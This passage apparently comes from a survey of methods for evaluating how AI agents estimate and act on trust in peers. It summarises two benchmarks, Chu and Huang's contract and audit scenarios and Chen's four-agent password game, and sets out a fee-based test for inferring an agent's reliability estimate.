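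The last column covers scenarios in which the best first choice was slightly worse in the short term but revealed more about a partner. Sonnet made that choice in only one of 15 cases. Seven of these scenarios had a matching version that offered the same kind of information through an explicit audit, and there Sonnet chose the audit every time. It paid to learn about a partner when offered an audit, but did not account for what it could learn by giving the partner work.

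A model can also change its behaviour in the right direction and still choose the wrong action. In one scenario, the best response was to keep the ordinary contract after a partner's success and to offer a performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure, which was too much protection in both cases.

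Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities of their partners' hidden states in 24 of the scenarios. Among 396 pairs of valid decisions made with the same history, 18 changed from wrong to right when the model had the probabilities, and 10 changed from right to wrong. Most decisions were right either way, so this was not a demanding test. Still, it shows that a model can keep making many of its mistakes even when its estimate is replaced with a perfect one.

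This benchmark would be well suited to testing a trained agent, because the designer could ask for a trust estimate before each decision and compare both the estimate and the decision with the correct values. Its main drawback is that the rules are explicit. An agent that does well when told how often a partner's state changes may do worse when it has to infer this from a messy record. Chu and Huang also ran each scenario only once per model, so the results don't show how consistent the models are.

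### Trust as fewer checks

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how much less an agent checks a teammate after some experience with it. Four agents play a series of games in which they must assemble a four-part password, and each knows only its own part. An agent can spend a coin to check another part, or it can submit a complete password. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it, but if no agent submits a password in a round, the game eliminates one at random.

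Three of the agents run on the model under test, and the fourth is scripted to be reliable or unreliable. Because some models check more than others whatever their teammates do, Chen compares each model with a version of itself that has no memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Reliable teammate | One failure in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
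| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable teammate, the first four models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. When the teammate failed in the first game, most of them cut their checks by less, though Sonnet checked no more than it did with a reliable teammate. When the teammate was reliable for three games and then failed twice, Sonnet's checks rose to 2.87 per game and Opus's to 2.51.

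These totals include checks on every teammate, so they measure trust in the team. Chen separately reports the share of checks aimed at the scripted agent. After the early failure, this share rose from 7% to 48% for GPT-5.1 and from 3% to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Opus and Sonnet it stayed at about a quarter, so they did not single out the teammate that had failed.

The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the scripted agent after failures in the first two games, compared with 24% after failures in the first and fifth games. By the end, a simple count of failures would give the same estimate of the agent's reliability for both records, and a count that gave more weight to recent results would give a lower estimate for the record with the later failure. But Chen did not calculate how much checking would have been best, so the difference doesn't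 show which response was the mistake.

Checking more often did not keep agents safe. In the games with failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.6 checks per game and survived 44% of the time, while GPT-5.1 made 1.9 and survived 84% of the time. Nearly all of Flash's deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password. This comparison depends on the game's penalty for delay, the puzzles were simple arithmetic, and each model had only five runs with the reliable teammate and ten for each pattern of failures.

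Chen makes no claim about what the models believe. Fewer checks could reflect a higher trust estimate or a different view of the risk. Sonnet 5's needless checks in Chu and Huang's benchmark are similarly ambiguous, since a model may check often because it misjudges the value of information.

### Combining the measures

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ECE | General overconfidence or underconfidence | Errors that cancel, and estimates with no knowledge behind them |
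| Brier score by peer and task, compared with a simple count | Whether the agent has learned more than each peer's average | Influence on live peers |
| Agents trained with and without the scoring reward | Changes in peers' success and in the choice of peers | Small effects, and faults that both sets of agents share |
| Fixed estimates with different instructions | Whether the agent could use its estimates better | Whether those estimates are accurate |
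| Decisions compared with a known best action | Whether reliance suits the evidence and the stakes | Wrong estimates that happen to lead to the right action |
| Number of paid checks | How behaviour responds to a peer's record | Whether a change comes from the estimate or from the agent's view of risk |

A designer can learn more by varying the fee for a check. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 10 and a check catches and repairs every error. The agent should then request a check whenever the fee is below 10(1 − q). If it accepts a fee of 2 but refuses a fee of 3, it is acting as if q were between 0.7 and 0.8. If it states a reliability of 0.95 for the same peer, either its decisions rely on a different estimate or it is using the stated one badly. Giving it the peer's true reliability and repeating the test would help separate these explanations.
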